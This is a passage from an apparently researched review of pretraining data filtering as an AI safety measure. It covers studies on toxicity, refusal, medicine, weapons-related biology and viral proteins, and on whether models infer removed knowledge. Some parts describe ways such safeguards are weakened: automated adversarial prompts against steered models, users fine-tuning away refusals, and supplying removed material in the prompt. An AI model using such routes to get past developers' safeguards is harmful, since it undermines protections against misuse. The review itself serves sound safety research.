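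$$\mathcal{E}_i=\max_{j\neq i}\,|v_i\cdot v_j|$$

Each $v$ has length 1, so the product is 0 for directions at right angles and 1 for directions along the same line. Entanglement matters for steering, which changes a model's behaviour by pushing its activations along a chosen direction. If the directions for toxicity and sport have an overlap of 0.6, pushing the activations one unit away from toxicity also pushes them 0.6 units away from sport.

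Three concepts in a two-dimensional space show the trade-off. If their directions are evenly spaced, each has an entanglement of 0.5. If one is nearly at right angles to the other two, its entanglement can fall to 0.17, but the other two are then close together, and each has an entanglement of 0.94. Li and colleagues suspected that concepts that are rare in a model's training data end up with high entanglement.

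They first tried this on a tiny model with four-dimensional activations. Its training data came from three simple random processes, each producing four distinct sequences, so the model had to fit 12 features into four dimensions. With $N$ features in $M$ dimensions, at least one pair must overlap by

$$\sqrt{\frac{N-M}{(N-1)M}}$$

or more, which here is 0.43. Li and colleagues made one of the processes rarer than the others and trained the model ten times at each level of rarity. The rare features were more entangled than the rest. As their share of the data grew, their entanglement fell towards the average for the other features, about 0.8.

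The main experiment used copies of Olmo-1B, an open language model with about a billion parameters, trained on a fixed amount of C4 plus posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for extreme content. The share of 4chan text ranged from 0 to 25% in steps of five points, with two models trained at each level. More 4chan text consistently made the models better at telling whether a ToxiGen statement was toxic. It had little effect on their general knowledge. Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, stayed between 31% and 33%, where guessing would give 25%.

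Li and colleagues then used probes, which are simple classifiers fitted to a model's activations to test what they distinguish. They fitted one to each of the model's 384 attention heads, the components that pass information between positions in a text, to separate toxic from harmless ToxiGen statements. On average, the probes were about one percentage point more accurate in the model with 25% 4chan text than in the model with none (95% confidence interval 0.67 to 1.18). This gain is small, and the interval may understate the uncertainty between training runs because it reflects variation between heads in two particular models. The gain was larger among the most accurate heads, which steering uses.

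The larger differences appeared when Li and colleagues tried to make the models less toxic. They used a prompt asking for respectful output, steering at three strengths, supervised fine-tuning on example answers, and direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. The table compares the clean model with the one trained on 10% 4chan text. Toxicity scores run from 0 to 100. RealToxicityPrompts is a set of unfinished passages chosen to elicit toxic continuations. The loss is measured on ordinary web text and shows how much each method damages the model's general ability.

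| Correction | ToxiGen toxicity, clean / 4chan | RealToxicityPrompts toxicity, clean / 4chan | Loss, clean / 4chan |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 / 49.5 | 31.2 / 46.1 | 2.60 / 2.62 |
| Prompt | 32.1 / 29.1 | 31.0 / 24.8 | 2.62 / 2.62 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 / 16.3 | 24.8 / 20.1 | 2.63 / 2.65 |
| Medium steering | 28.3 / 8.2 | 20.4 / 14.3 | 2.72 / 2.85 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 / 2.6 | 13.3 / 7.1 | 2.88 / 3.23 |
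| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.3 / 37.6 | 28.0 / 25.8 | 2.68 / 2.71 |
| DPO | 38.9 / 27.5 | 29.7 / 13.0 | 2.71 / 2.73 |

The 4chan model was more toxic than the clean model without correction, but less toxic after every kind of correction. The benefit of steering peaked at around 10% 4chan text and declined above that.

The advantage from steering is smaller than it looks, because the same steering strength did more damage to the 4chan model. On RealToxicityPrompts, medium steering brought the 4chan model's toxicity to 14.3 at a loss of 2.85, and strong steering brought the clean model's to 13.3 at a loss of 2.88, which is a similar trade-off. On ToxiGen, the 4chan model is still clearly less toxic at any given loss. If the only change were that the toxicity direction had become less entangled, the same push should have done less damage elsewhere, not more. Perhaps the same nominal strength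 produces a larger push in a model that represents toxicity more strongly. Li and colleagues measured probe accuracy in the language models, not entanglement itself, so the proposed mechanism remains a guess.

The DPO result is better evidence. DPO barely improved the clean model on RealToxicityPrompts, but it lowered the 4chan model's score from 46.1 to 13.0, and the two models ended with nearly the same loss. Li and colleagues also attacked the steered models with automatically generated prompts designed to provoke harmful answers. The attacks succeeded 38.5% of the time against the 4chan model and 46% against the clean one. With only 200 prompts, that gap could easily be due to chance.

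An older experiment on steering had the opposite result. Welbl and colleagues also steered their toxicity-filtered models, but with a different method. With toxic prompts, the chance of at least one toxic text in 25 attempts was 76% for the steered model trained on all of C4 and 37% for the steered model with the strictest filter. Steering reduced toxicity by a similar proportion in both, so the filtered model remained less toxic.

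Welbl and colleagues filtered toxic text out of C4, Li and colleagues added 4chan text to it, and both groups got less toxic output after steering. These results may not conflict, since a high concentration of 4chan text could teach a model something that C4's few abusive pages do not. Perspective API rates about 0.6% of C4's documents as toxic, and 4.3% of those in GPT-2's training corpus. A corpus that is one tenth 4chan is therefore much more toxic than what most developers would get by leaving out a toxicity filter, so Li's experiment provides little evidence about whether an ordinary filter makes a model harder to correct.

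### Refusal after training on safe text

Refusing a harmful request is a different task from detecting an insult, and Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) tested it in *Safety Pretraining* with models of 1.7 billion parameters. They built a classifier that rates the harmfulness of text from 0 to 5 and trained one model only on text rated 0. All their models then received the same kind of post-training, which included examples of refusals, and afterwards nearly always refused harmful requests.

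The differences appeared after further fine-tuning on school mathematics problems. The model trained on unfiltered text complied with 38.8% of harmful requests, and the model trained only on the safest text with 43.8%. Maini and colleagues conclude that a model that has never seen unsafe patterns does not learn how to respond to them. Their safest-text model had also learned from a narrower corpus, which might have weakened its refusals for other reasons, and the five-point gap is modest. Still, the result contradicts the idea that deleting unsafe text is enough to make a model refuse. Adding rewritten versions of the unsafe text, along with examples of refusals, worked much better than deletion.

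### Removing medicine

Rathi and Radford got a different result when they tried to keep models from learning medicine by removing it from the training data. They trained models of between 61 million and 1.8 billion parameters on educational web pages. Their definition of medicine included diagnosis, drugs, physiology, infectious disease and neurology, but not psychology, public health or non-medical genetics.

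They compared document deletion with the two token-level methods described earlier, loss masking and placeholders. Their classifier marked 18% of documents as medical, but only about half of the tokens in those documents were medical, so deletion also discarded a lot of harmless text. It still left many medical tokens in the data, because 77% of all documents contained at least one. With loss masking, a model may still learn something about medical tokens because it reads them as context, but placeholders prevent this.

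The placeholder method removed the most medical ability. Rathi and Radford calculated that an unfiltered model would need only about one thirtieth of the training computation to match their largest document-deletion model at predicting medical text, and less than one seven-thousandth to match their largest placeholder model. All the filtered models scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions, but did not get noticeably worse at subjects outside biology and medicine. The removal was fairly durable. Fine-tuning on medical text could restore the lost ability, but this took 13 times as many tokens for the placeholder model as for an unfiltered model that had gone through a leading method for unlearning a subject after pretraining.

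The models were still good at recognising medicine. Rathi and Radford fitted probes to classify individual tokens as medical or not. Small models trained with token filtering did somewhat worse than unfiltered ones, but the gap closed as the models grew.

To test refusal, the researchers fine-tuned chat versions of the 1.8-billion-parameter models to decline common health questions while answering general instructions normally. They then tested the models on new prompts of both kinds, and repeated the fine-tuning three times.

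| Filtering method | Refusal of health questions | Refusal of general instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Placeholders | twice the unfiltered model's rate | no notable increase |
| Loss masking | slightly below the unfiltered model's rate | rare |
| Document deletion | only slightly above its rate for general instructions | nearly as frequent as for health questions |

The placeholder model knew the least about medicine and was the easiest to train to refuse medical questions, contrary to what Wu's argument predicts. But it refused only twice as often as the unfiltered model, so the unfiltered model refused at most half of the health questions, even though it had been fine-tuned to refuse all of them. Commercial assistants get far more safety training, and the unfiltered model might catch up with more training.

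The poor result for document deletion partly depends on how the model had to refuse. When Rathi and Radford trained the models to refuse with a single special token instead of a sentence, the model trained with document deletion rarely refused general instructions and did only slightly worse than the unfiltered model on health questions. Its trouble with written refusals therefore doesn't seem to come from being unable to identify medical questions.

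Without refusal training, the filtered models tried to answer. Some answers were repetitive nonsense, and others were fluent but false. Asked how adults usually get botulism, a form of food poisoning, the model trained with loss masking blamed bullying, peer pressure and social media. The placeholder model recommended "regular lung cleaning" to someone asking whether lung cancer can be cured. It answered health questions correctly less than a tenth as often as the unfiltered model did. The models' activations distinguished medicine from other subjects, but this did not lead them to admit ignorance or to decline until someone trained them to. The failure to admit ignorance was a problem of confidence as much as of recognising the subject.

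### A subject and a manner of speech

Rathi and Radford argue that their results are compatible with the studies of toxicity. A model trained without medical text has rarely seen words such as "thrombus", so it can refuse medical questions just by distinguishing unfamiliar material from familiar. Toxic language is mostly made of ordinary words. Perspective API's definition, which Welbl and colleagues adopt, covers rude, disrespectful or unreasonable language that is likely to make someone leave a discussion, and such language can be about any topic. A model trained on filtered text has still seen nearly all the words in an insult many times, though rarely used that way, so the words look familiar.

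This explanation implies that a filtered model can recognise a question as medical but has little ability to identify which part of medicine it concerns. Rathi and Radford tested this with papers on neurology and on infectious disease. Probes separated either field from non-medical text about equally well in filtered and unfiltered models. But they were substantially worse at separating the two fields from each other in models trained with token filtering than in models trained on unfiltered text or with document deletion.

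The explanation predicts this, but the test used only the smallest models, with 61 million parameters. At that size, models trained with token filtering were also worse at separating medicine from everything else, and that gap closed in larger models. The gap between subfields might also close in larger models.

The ranking of the three methods in the refusal test also fits. Placeholders hide medical words most completely and produced the best refusals. Loss masking leaves the words in the model's input, and document deletion leaves them scattered through the many pages it keeps. These two methods make medical vocabulary more familiar to the model than placeholders do, and they led to worse refusals.

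Some of the models' mistakes show the same difficulty within medicine. When someone asked how to tell a cold from Covid, all three filtered models began to discuss temperatures below some number of degrees. They had learned the everyday meaning of "cold" from ordinary text and applied it here. If a model recognises a removed subject by its unfamiliar vocabulary, it could fail to recognise a request that avoids the technical terms. Rathi and Radford did not test this, but many of their health questions, which came from ordinary people's searches, used a technical term.

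The contrast between toxicity and medicine is less clear than this account suggests, because the experiments also changed the training data in different ways. The toxicity studies added or removed whole documents, while Rathi and Radford got good refusals only from token-level filtering. When they deleted whole documents, refusals got worse, much as one would expect from the toxicity studies. The method of removal may therefore matter as much as the kind of material. Someone could separate the two by applying token-level filtering to abusive passages and then testing detection, but it's hard to say which tokens to remove from an insult made of ordinary words.

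The probe results also differ less than the headline findings. Li and colleagues found a difference of about one percentage point between models trained with and without 4chan text, and Rathi and Radford found filtered models only marginally worse at identifying medicine. Both results suggest that filtering has a small effect on what a probe can distinguish in a model's activations. The findings differ more on how easily later training can put those distinctions to use.

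O'Brien and colleagues offer another way to reconcile the evidence. They distinguish precise knowledge, such as how to carry out a laboratory procedure, from propensities, such as being rude or trying to comply with a harmful request. A propensity requires no special information, so a model can show it without having read many examples. They suggest that filtering can reliably suppress precise knowledge but not propensities, and that a model may need to understand harmful behaviour in order to resist it only when that behaviour is a propensity.

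Their account is mainly about whether filtering suppresses a behaviour, while Rathi and Radford's is about whether the model can still recognise what the filter removed. Financial fraud could show the difference. Sophisticated fraud takes specific know-how, so filtering should make a model worse at it. But fraud is usually described in everyday words about money and trust, so a filtered model might find a request for help with it hard to recognise. Slurs are the reverse case. A filtered model could learn to treat these distinctive words as unfamiliar, but it could still be abusive without them. None of these studies tested either case separately.

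### Larger models and more dangerous subjects

All of these models are far smaller than current commercial ones, and it isn't clear which way the results would change with size. Wu expected filtering to become less effective as models improved, but Rathi and Radford found that it suppressed medical knowledge more strongly in larger models. They warn that the trend could reverse if a sufficiently capable model can learn a dangerous skill from the few examples a filter misses, or from material a user supplies. Neither Longpre and colleagues nor Li and colleagues compared how well filtered models of different sizes detect toxicity.

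*A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) compares models trained on a large pool of web text with models trained on versions of it filtered for quality. The smallest model, with 15 million parameters, seemed unlikely ever to do better when trained on the unfiltered pool than on most of the filtered versions. Larger models eventually did better with the unfiltered pool if they trained for long enough, and the larger the model, the earlier this happened. Because the ranking of a filtered and an unfiltered corpus can reverse with scale, the benefits that Longpre and colleagues found from quality filtering are especially hard to extrapolate. These experiments measured prediction, however, so they don't show that recognition would follow the same pattern.

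Medicine may also be an unusually easy subject to refuse. It is large and has a distinctive vocabulary, and Rathi and Radford tested refusals against general instructions from which they had removed medical questions. They did not check whether the models would wrongly refuse questions about neighbouring subjects such as ordinary biology. A developer might want a model to refuse questions about weaponising a virus but still answer questions about vaccines. If the filter had removed most of the text on both, distinguishing them would be more like separating neurology from infectious disease than separating medicine from everything else. Rathi and Radford acknowledge that filtering doesn't allow such fine control within the removed material. A model that refused everything unfamiliar would still be safe in this case, but it would also refuse the questions about vaccines.

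## What a model can still say about a removed subject

Developers who delete text about biological weapons still want their model to explain how a vaccine works. The two subjects share vocabulary, methods and often documents, so a filter could weaken the model's knowledge of both. The filter could also fail if the remaining biology is enough for the model to answer questions about the deleted material. Three experiments measured both effects by training models with and without a filter, then testing them on the removed subject and on related ones.

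### Text about weapons

Chen and colleagues at Anthropic used a small language model, fine-tuned on labelled examples, to delete text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They did not report what share of the corpus this removed.

Chen and colleagues measured the effect of filtering with WMDP, a public set of four-option multiple-choice questions on knowledge related to building weapons of mass destruction. Guessing scores 25%. The model trained on unfiltered data scored 33.7%, and the one trained on filtered data scored 30.8%. They call this a 33% reduction because the score above chance fell from 8.7 points to 5.8.

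To get a rough sense of what such scores mean, suppose a model either knows an answer or guesses at random. If it knows a share $k$ of the answers, its expected score $s$ is

$$s=k+\frac{1-k}{4},\qquad\text{so}\qquad k=\frac{s-0.25}{0.75}$$

By this formula, the unfiltered model had learned about 12% of the answers and the filtered one about 8%. The experiment couldn't have shown a large effect because the unfiltered model had learned so little.

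Chen and colleagues tested their models on chemistry and biology questions from MMLU, which are close to the removed subject, and on prose, code, mathematics and MMLU as a whole, which are further from it. When they set the filter too aggressively, it mainly damaged chemistry and biology. At the threshold they chose, scores didn't drop significantly on any of the tests of harmless knowledge. They had tried several thresholds and reported the details of this one, so the result may make the filter look slightly better than it is. They trained models of only one size, which they describe as medium, so the experiment can't show whether scale matters.

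### Dual-use biology

O'Brien and colleagues used a much less selective filter to remove a narrower subject. Their strict blocklist deleted 8.42% of the documents in the main phase of pretraining and 9.36% in the final phase. Their milder filter differed only in the final phase, where it deleted 4.96%. All their models had 6.9 billion parameters, so this experiment can't show an effect of scale either.

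They used the biology part of WMDP, which is seriously flawed as a test of knowledge because always choosing the longest option scores 46%. To reduce the problem, they set aside 405 questions that three other language models had all answered correctly from the options alone, which left 868. They also ran a harder version that hides the options from the model. It counts an answer as correct if the model assigns the right option a higher probability than each of the three wrong ones, after adjusting for length. Guessing scores 25% in both versions.

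| Model | Removed biology, options visible | Removed biology, options hidden | MMLU | Average of four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% | 56.1% |
| Strict filter | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% | 55.5% |
| Milder filter | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% | 57.9% |

The strict filter brought the model down to chance when the answer options were hidden, but the two filters removed only about half of the score above chance when the options were visible. Visible options probably help because a model can reject one that conflicts with ordinary biology, even if it has never read about the question's topic. On the 405 questions that other models could guess, the strictly filtered model scored 49%, compared with 73% for the unfiltered model.

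The filtered models may have scored low because they had seen fewer exam questions, rather than less biology. To check this, O'Brien and colleagues trained the unfiltered model and the mildly filtered one on almost 99,000 multiple-choice documents, which they had also filtered with the blocklist. Both models gained about two percentage points on the removed biology, and the gap between them stayed at nearly ten points.

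The losses outside the subject were small. Both models that used the strict filter in the final phase lost about 1.7 points on MMLU, so that drop may be real. The higher average for the milder filter comes almost entirely from a seven-point rise on one test, in which a model predicts the last word of a passage. Deleting biology is unlikely to have caused that rise, and if scores can vary that much between training runs, the experiment could easily have missed a small loss.

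The losses were surprisingly small given the blocklist's low precision. When O'Brien and colleagues added the second classifier to the main phase with an ordinary threshold of 0.5, the filter deleted only 0.94% of documents, about a ninth of what the blocklist alone removed. Even this milder filter mistakenly deleted an encyclopedia entry about a basketball tournament cut short by Covid, a news report on oil prices and a question about protecting computer code. Discussion of the pandemic was a common cause of these mistakes. A model trained on the remaining text might therefore know less about the economic and social effects of Covid, which none of the tests covered. O'Brien and colleagues took the small losses as a sign that deleting too little is a more common problem than deleting too much.

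They also tested high-school and college biology but published those scores only as a chart. They describe the effects of filtering on general abilities as minor. They left virology and medical genetics out of this test because both overlap heavily with WMDP. Virology and medical genetics are the harmless subjects closest to the removed one, and the ones a vaccine researcher would most want the model to keep.

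### Viral proteins

Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of scale directly, using proteins instead of text, in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*. A protein is a chain of amino acids, which biologists write as a string of letters. A protein language model learns by predicting hidden letters in these strings. Some developers of biological models leave viral sequences out of the training data to make the models less useful for designing a dangerous virus.

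Maiwald and colleagues trained models with 8 million, 35 million, 150 million, 650 million and 3 billion parameters, all on the same number of tokens. They used several nested filters. The narrowest deleted only proteins from viruses that infect humans, 0.11% of the entries. The broadest deleted all viral proteins and their close non-viral relatives, 4.8% of the entries.

Deleting all viral proteins from the training data reduced performance on those proteins more in larger models. One test measures the rank correlation between a model's predictions about mutations and laboratory measurements. The deletion had no significant effect on this correlation in the three smaller models, but lowered it by 0.068 at 650 million parameters and by 0.124 at 3 billion. Another test uses a probe to predict which parts of a protein touch each other. The probe's precision on viral proteins fell by 1.6 percentage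 points at 150 million parameters, 1.7 at 650 million and 2.8 at 3 billion.

Filtering barely changed the models' performance on non-viral proteins. The loss on these proteins changed by no more than 0.008 at any model size, whereas the broadest filter raised the loss on viral proteins by 0.161 at 650 million parameters. In the two largest models, the probe became slightly more precise on non-viral proteins, perhaps because these proteins made up more of the fixed training budget.

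Filtered models improved at viral proteins as they got larger, but more slowly than unfiltered models did. Between the smallest and the largest model, the mutation correlation for viral proteins rose by 0.196 without a filter and by 0.071 with one. The filtered models got about 36% of the unfiltered models' improvement on viral proteins (95% confidence interval 13% to 60%) and 99% of it on non-viral proteins. If this continues, a large filtered model could eventually do better on a removed subject than a small unfiltered model does, even though the gap between models of equal size keeps growing.

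Language models show a similar pattern. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) trained models with 50 million to 5 billion parameters. They found that as model size increased, the gap between filtered and unfiltered models widened on removed subjects but stayed small on others. Rathi and Radford had found the same when they removed medicine from the training data.

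The drop in performance on viral proteins varied widely between families of viruses. Retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, account for more than three quarters of the largest model's total drop in predicting hidden amino acids. As with Anthropic's model, filtering can only remove what a model would otherwise have learned, and the unfiltered models were best at retroviruses. For some other families, filtering hardly changed the predictions about mutations.

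Maiwald and colleagues trained only one model for each combination of size and filter, so some differences between sizes may be due to chance. They also trained each model for less than a third of the steps used for the original models of this design. The gap on viral proteins was still growing when training stopped, so longer training would probably have increased it.

### How sharp the boundary is

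When Maiwald and colleagues removed only some families of viruses from the training data, the 650-million-parameter model got worse mostly on those families. Training on other viruses made up for little of that decline.

Removing content this precisely is easier with proteins than with text, because a public database records which organism each protein comes from. Text has no such labels, and a single page can cover several subjects. A removed subject may also have more in common with the remaining text than the removed proteins have with the remaining proteins.

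Roland and colleagues tested an extreme example of overlap with two million computer-written children's stories on 48 topics. They trained small models without some of the topics and compared their losses on those topics with an unfiltered model's losses at different points in its training. A model that had never seen a story about a deadline or time limit predicted such stories as well as the unfiltered model did after 65% of its training. Rathi and Radford's medical filters left their largest models much further behind.

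A model can predict a children's story about a deadline fairly well without having learned anything specific about deadlines, because children's stories share most of their words, grammar and plots. Medicine, by contrast, has its own vocabulary. Testing a model on how well it predicts text also tends to overstate its knowledge, since most words in any passage are ordinary.

### Recalling, reading and warning

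Suppose a filter has deleted every account of a dangerous drug interaction from the training data. If someone asks the model what happens when a patient takes the two drugs together, it has to recall a fact. If someone pastes in the leaflet that came with the drugs and asks what it says about the combination, the model only has to use a fact in the prompt. If someone asking for help with a holiday mentions having just started both drugs, the model has to recognise a danger that nobody asked about before it can warn them.

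O'Brien and colleagues compared the first two abilities. They had a language model write a multiple-choice question about each of 1,000 abstracts from papers on the removed biology. The questions were meant to be hard for a non-expert without the abstract and trivial with it. The filtered models scored close to chance without the abstracts, but did nearly as well as the unfiltered model when the abstracts were in the prompt.

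These results make sense because recalling and reading depend on different parts of the training data. To answer from memory, a model needs parameters that link the question to its answer, and it would have learned this link from the documents the filter deleted. When the passage is in the prompt, the model has to find the sentence that matches the question and pick the option that matches that sentence. It can learn to do this from news reports, recipes, manuals and school exercises, nearly all of which the filter keeps. Unfamiliar terms need not be an obstacle, since a reader who has never heard of an enzyme can still find its name in a paragraph.

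*Position* states as a general rule that a model can't produce information missing from its pretraining data unless later training or its context supplies it. The open-book test shows how much the exception for context matters. A model may also be able to reconstruct some missing facts from scattered hints.

The filtered models did not quite match the unfiltered one, even with the abstracts. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a model does best when it combines the text it is given with what it learned in training. A passage that assumes a lot of background would presumably widen the gap. A filtered model could also misread the passage, much as Rathi and Radford's models misread the word "cold". Each test question could be answered from a single abstract, so the test doesn't show whether a filtered model can combine several papers, detect an error in one of them or apply a finding to a new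 case.

None of the three experiments tested warnings. Supplying the missing text can't help the person planning a holiday, because that person doesn't know any text is needed and the model can't detect the gap. The nearest evidence is the poor answers that Rathi and Radford's filtered models gave to health questions, but those questions were directly about the medical problem. Some useful warnings need little specific knowledge. A model that has learned only that drugs can interact could still suggest asking a pharmacist, but it would have to do so for harmless combinations too.

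### Models that search the web

If a filtered model can search the web, it can find many of the facts it never learned. How much the filter still matters depends largely on what the search returns.

The open-book test simulates a perfect search that always returns one relevant and correct passage. Real searches also return irrelevant, outdated and contradictory pages. A model with little background knowledge may be worse at choosing search terms and at judging which sources to trust. Filtering could therefore still make it less useful to both honest and malicious users, though O'Brien and colleagues did not test this.

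One argument is that anyone who can give a model a search tool could also use the tool directly, so the model may add little. This is convincing for a single fact that a layperson could find and understand, but less so for a task that involves reading hundreds of technical papers, where a model could save someone weeks of work.

Search also helps only if the model uses it. An assistant can look up the answer to a direct question about two drugs, but in the holiday example it would first have to suspect a problem. A developer could get around this by having the system automatically check every drug a user mentions.

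Developers can stop a model from using information in its prompt as well as from recalling it. O'Brien and colleagues tried circuit breaking, a post-training method that disrupts a model's internal processing when it deals with a chosen subject. Filtered models with circuit breaking resisted answering the biology questions even when the prompt included the abstract. The same protection would stop a doctor or vaccine researcher from using the model to read a paper on the subject.

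O'Brien and colleagues see a model's ability to use supplied text as an advantage for companies that host their own models. A company could keep dual-use knowledge in a separate database and connect the model to it only for trusted users. This wouldn't protect a model that anyone can download, because users could add whatever documents they liked.

### Benefits and costs of ignorance

The case for filtering out dangerous facts is strongest for downloadable models, because their developers can't monitor how people use them and users can train away refusals. A model that never learned a dangerous fact can't recall it, even when it doesn't refuse to answer. But further training on relevant data can restore what a filter removed, though the effort required varies.

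Developers have to weigh this against the interests of people who need the same knowledge for good reasons. Roland and colleagues give the examples of vaccine manufacture, which overlaps with the knowledge needed for biological weapons, and cybersecurity knowledge, which both defenders and attackers use.

Researchers have measured some of these drawbacks much better than others. Filters aimed at weapons or dual-use biology cause little or no loss on general exams, and Anthropic's filter caused no significant loss on chemistry and biology questions. Rathi and Radford measured a severe loss for people seeking medical advice, but their filter targeted nearly all of medicine. None of the experiments measured how much a narrower filter against biological weapons would affect a doctor treating an infection, or how much worse a security team would do with a model that had never read about attacks.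 There are also no measurements of missed warnings. The small losses on general exams are weak evidence about these cases, because the exams contain few questions that close to the removed subject.

Unlearning, another method of removal, which edits a trained model's parameters, gives some idea of the risk to neighbouring subjects. Lee, Han and Yun (2026), in *Mark, Don't Erase*, tested it among other ways to keep models from answering hazardous biology questions. In a test of written answers with a 14-billion-parameter model, the best unlearning method lowered the share of correct answers to ordinary virology questions from 34.3% to 24.7%. The model also answered 91% of the hazardous questions incorrectly and refused almost none of them. Pretraining filters may do less damage to neighbouring subjects, but O'Brien and colleagues left virology out of their test of harmless biology.

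Lee and colleagues argue that a model needs hazardous knowledge to refuse hazardous questions without also refusing ordinary ones. They trained a model to answer hazardous questions after a special marker and to refuse the same questions without it. When tested on written answers, this model refused 30% of the ordinary virology questions, while a model trained only to refuse hazardous questions refused 48%. They then varied the share of correct answers in the marked examples. Models that retained more hazardous knowledge tended to be better at refusing only the hazardous questions. The rank correlation was 0.54 across 24 training runs, so knowledge explains only part of the difference.

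This seems to conflict with the good refusals of Rathi and Radford's placeholder model. But Lee and colleagues' models had a harder task, because they had to separate hazardous biology from ordinary virology, while the placeholder model had to separate medicine from everything else.

Governments could also use the same filters for censorship. *Position* adds that someone who filters or manipulates a public corpus can influence other models trained on it without their developers knowing.

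Roland and colleagues propose giving different users different amounts of knowledge. They add a small module to the model for each sensitive subject. During training, text on that subject always updates its module but only sometimes updates the rest of the model. Removing the module leaves a model that behaves much like one trained on filtered text, while keeping it preserves the knowledge for authorised users. They tested this on virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language, using a model with 800 million parameters. Training one model to support five combinations of subjects took a fifth as much compute as training five separately filtered models.

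A hospital or a security company could apply for access to such a system. Someone who urgently needs safety advice probably wouldn't have applied in advance, so they would get the filtered model.

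## Whether a model can infer what is missing

A filtered model could make up for a deletion in two ways. It could infer the removed content from the text that remains, or it could infer that something was removed and be less confident about the subject. A model might do only one of these. For example, it might infer from pharmacology that two drugs are dangerous together without inferring that reports of deaths had been deleted, or it might infer that reports were deleted but not what they contained.

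### Reconstructing content from scattered hints

In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein and colleagues (2024) asked whether a model could recover a censored fact by combining indirect evidence from many training documents. They call this inductive out-of-context reasoning because the evidence appears only in training, not in the prompt.

In one task, researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 on the distances and directions between known cities and five hidden cities, which were identified only by codes such as "City 50337". One of the five was Paris. Every known city was at least 2,000 kilometres away, so a single distance only placed the hidden city somewhere on a large circle, but several such circles cross at one point. When asked to name the hidden cities, the models were right 56% of the time on average. They also gave an average probability of 57% to the right local food when the other options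 came from neighbouring countries, although none of the fine-tuning documents mentioned food.

The other four tasks hid more abstract information.

| Hidden information | Training examples | Result |
|---|---|---|
| How biased a coin is | Single flips | The probabilities the models gave separated a 0.7 coin from a 0.8 coin in 22 of 24 GPT-3.5 models and 8 of 8 GPT-4 models |
| A function, such as adding 14 | Single inputs and outputs | Correct definitions for most simple functions, but trouble with more complex ones |
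| Which two of five functions are in use | Groups of three inputs and outputs, with no function named | Better than the baseline, but poor |
| Variables that are each 0 or 1 | Whether sums of several variables are odd or even | An average probability of 80% on the right value |

Telling the two coins apart with 90% confidence takes at least 122 flips, so the models must have combined evidence from many flips. Treutlein and colleagues also tried putting up to 200 of the training documents in GPT-3.5's prompt instead of training it on them. They didn't let the model reason in writing, and it did worse on every task than it had after training.

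GPT-4 beat GPT-3.5 on all four tasks that both models attempted. Treutlein and colleagues still thought the models of 2024 were unlikely to reconstruct dangerous knowledge this way, because doing so would take much more complex reasoning. Models have improved greatly since then, so I wouldn't put much weight on that judgement now. The later studies below test other kinds of inference and don't repeat these tasks on the strongest current models.

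### Beliefs that the text never states

Training text can also imply an attitude. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*, drew on a theory behind cognitive behavioural therapy that a core belief about oneself shapes how a person reacts, copes and explains events. They trained ten open models of 1.7 to 70 billion parameters on short reactions to everyday events, such as a late bus. Each set of reactions expressed one of six beliefs: that one is worthless, unlovable or incapable, or the opposite of one of these. At most 1.2% of the reactions contained words that named a belief.

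The models then answered a questionnaire written by clinicians, choosing one of six replies to each situation. Some parts covered topics the training had not, such as how people cope or explain events. On these parts, the share of choices that matched the trained belief rose 14 to 24 percentage points from 16.7%, the level expected by chance. Wu and colleagues also rated each training sentence by how easily a reader could infer the belief from it, then trained one copy of a model on the easier half and another on the harder half. The harder half had a smaller effect overall, but the effect spread to the untrained parts in the same proportion, so a few giveaway sentences don't explain the rise.

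A filter that deletes explicit statements of a prejudice could therefore leave behind many comments by people who hold it, and a model might learn the prejudice from those. The effect would probably be weaker than in this experiment, where each model trained on reactions from one belief, because a pretraining corpus mixes the beliefs of millions of people. The effect weakened when Wu and colleagues mixed in reactions from a second belief.

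In both studies, the models also had the concept before they inferred it. GPT-3.5's pretraining had covered where Paris is and what people eat there. Wu and colleagues reproduced part of their effect by adding a single direction to the activations of an untrained model, which suggests that training partly selected a belief the model could already represent. Neither study shows a model building up knowledge of a subject that was missing from its pretraining.

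### When deletion works

Marosi and Antal (2026), in *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, tested this harder case by withholding skills from the start of training. In one experiment, chess models learned only from games without a check, which is an attack on the king that the player must answer at once. The researchers then showed the models the first check in new games. The legal reply that the models ranked highest was the one the player had made in 65% to 68% of games, compared with 68% to 71% for models trained on all games. Games without checks evidently teach a model nearly as much about which reply is good as all games do.

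It is less effective at teaching a model that a check must be answered. Another model was given chess games containing checks but was never trained to predict the replies. It gave 48% of its probability to moves that ignored the check, compared with 2% for a model with full training.

Conventions can be harder still to infer. SMILES, a notation for writing molecules as strings of characters, marks the two ends of a ring with the same digit. A model that never trained on predicting the closing digits gave the right digit a probability of 0.0004. The probability was 0.36 two training steps after the researchers restored those examples. The model had probably learned much of what it needed to know about rings, but not how to mark their ends.

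Marosi and Antal measure the contribution of the rest of the corpus with a quantity they call corpus support, $\tau$. They compare two chess models that predict everything else equally well, one trained with the replies to check and one without. The odds that the second model gives to a legal reply, rather than one that leaves the king under attack, are

$$\frac{\tau}{1+\tau}$$

times the first model's odds. As the models improved, $\tau$ fell from about 0.15 to 0.015, so this ratio fell from 13% to 1.5%. Indirect evidence counts for less, relative to direct examples, as a model gets better. This fits the earlier finding that the gap between filtered and unfiltered models widens with scale.

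Results for facts are mixed. In *Under the Influence* (2026), deleting from two corpora the text that supported a set of facts lowered accuracy on those facts by only 3.7 and 3.2 percentage points. But accuracy may have had little room to fall, since the unfiltered model trained on Wikipedia answered only 13.4% of the full test correctly. In the biology experiment by O'Brien and colleagues, the strict filter reduced the model's accuracy to chance when the test hid the answer options.

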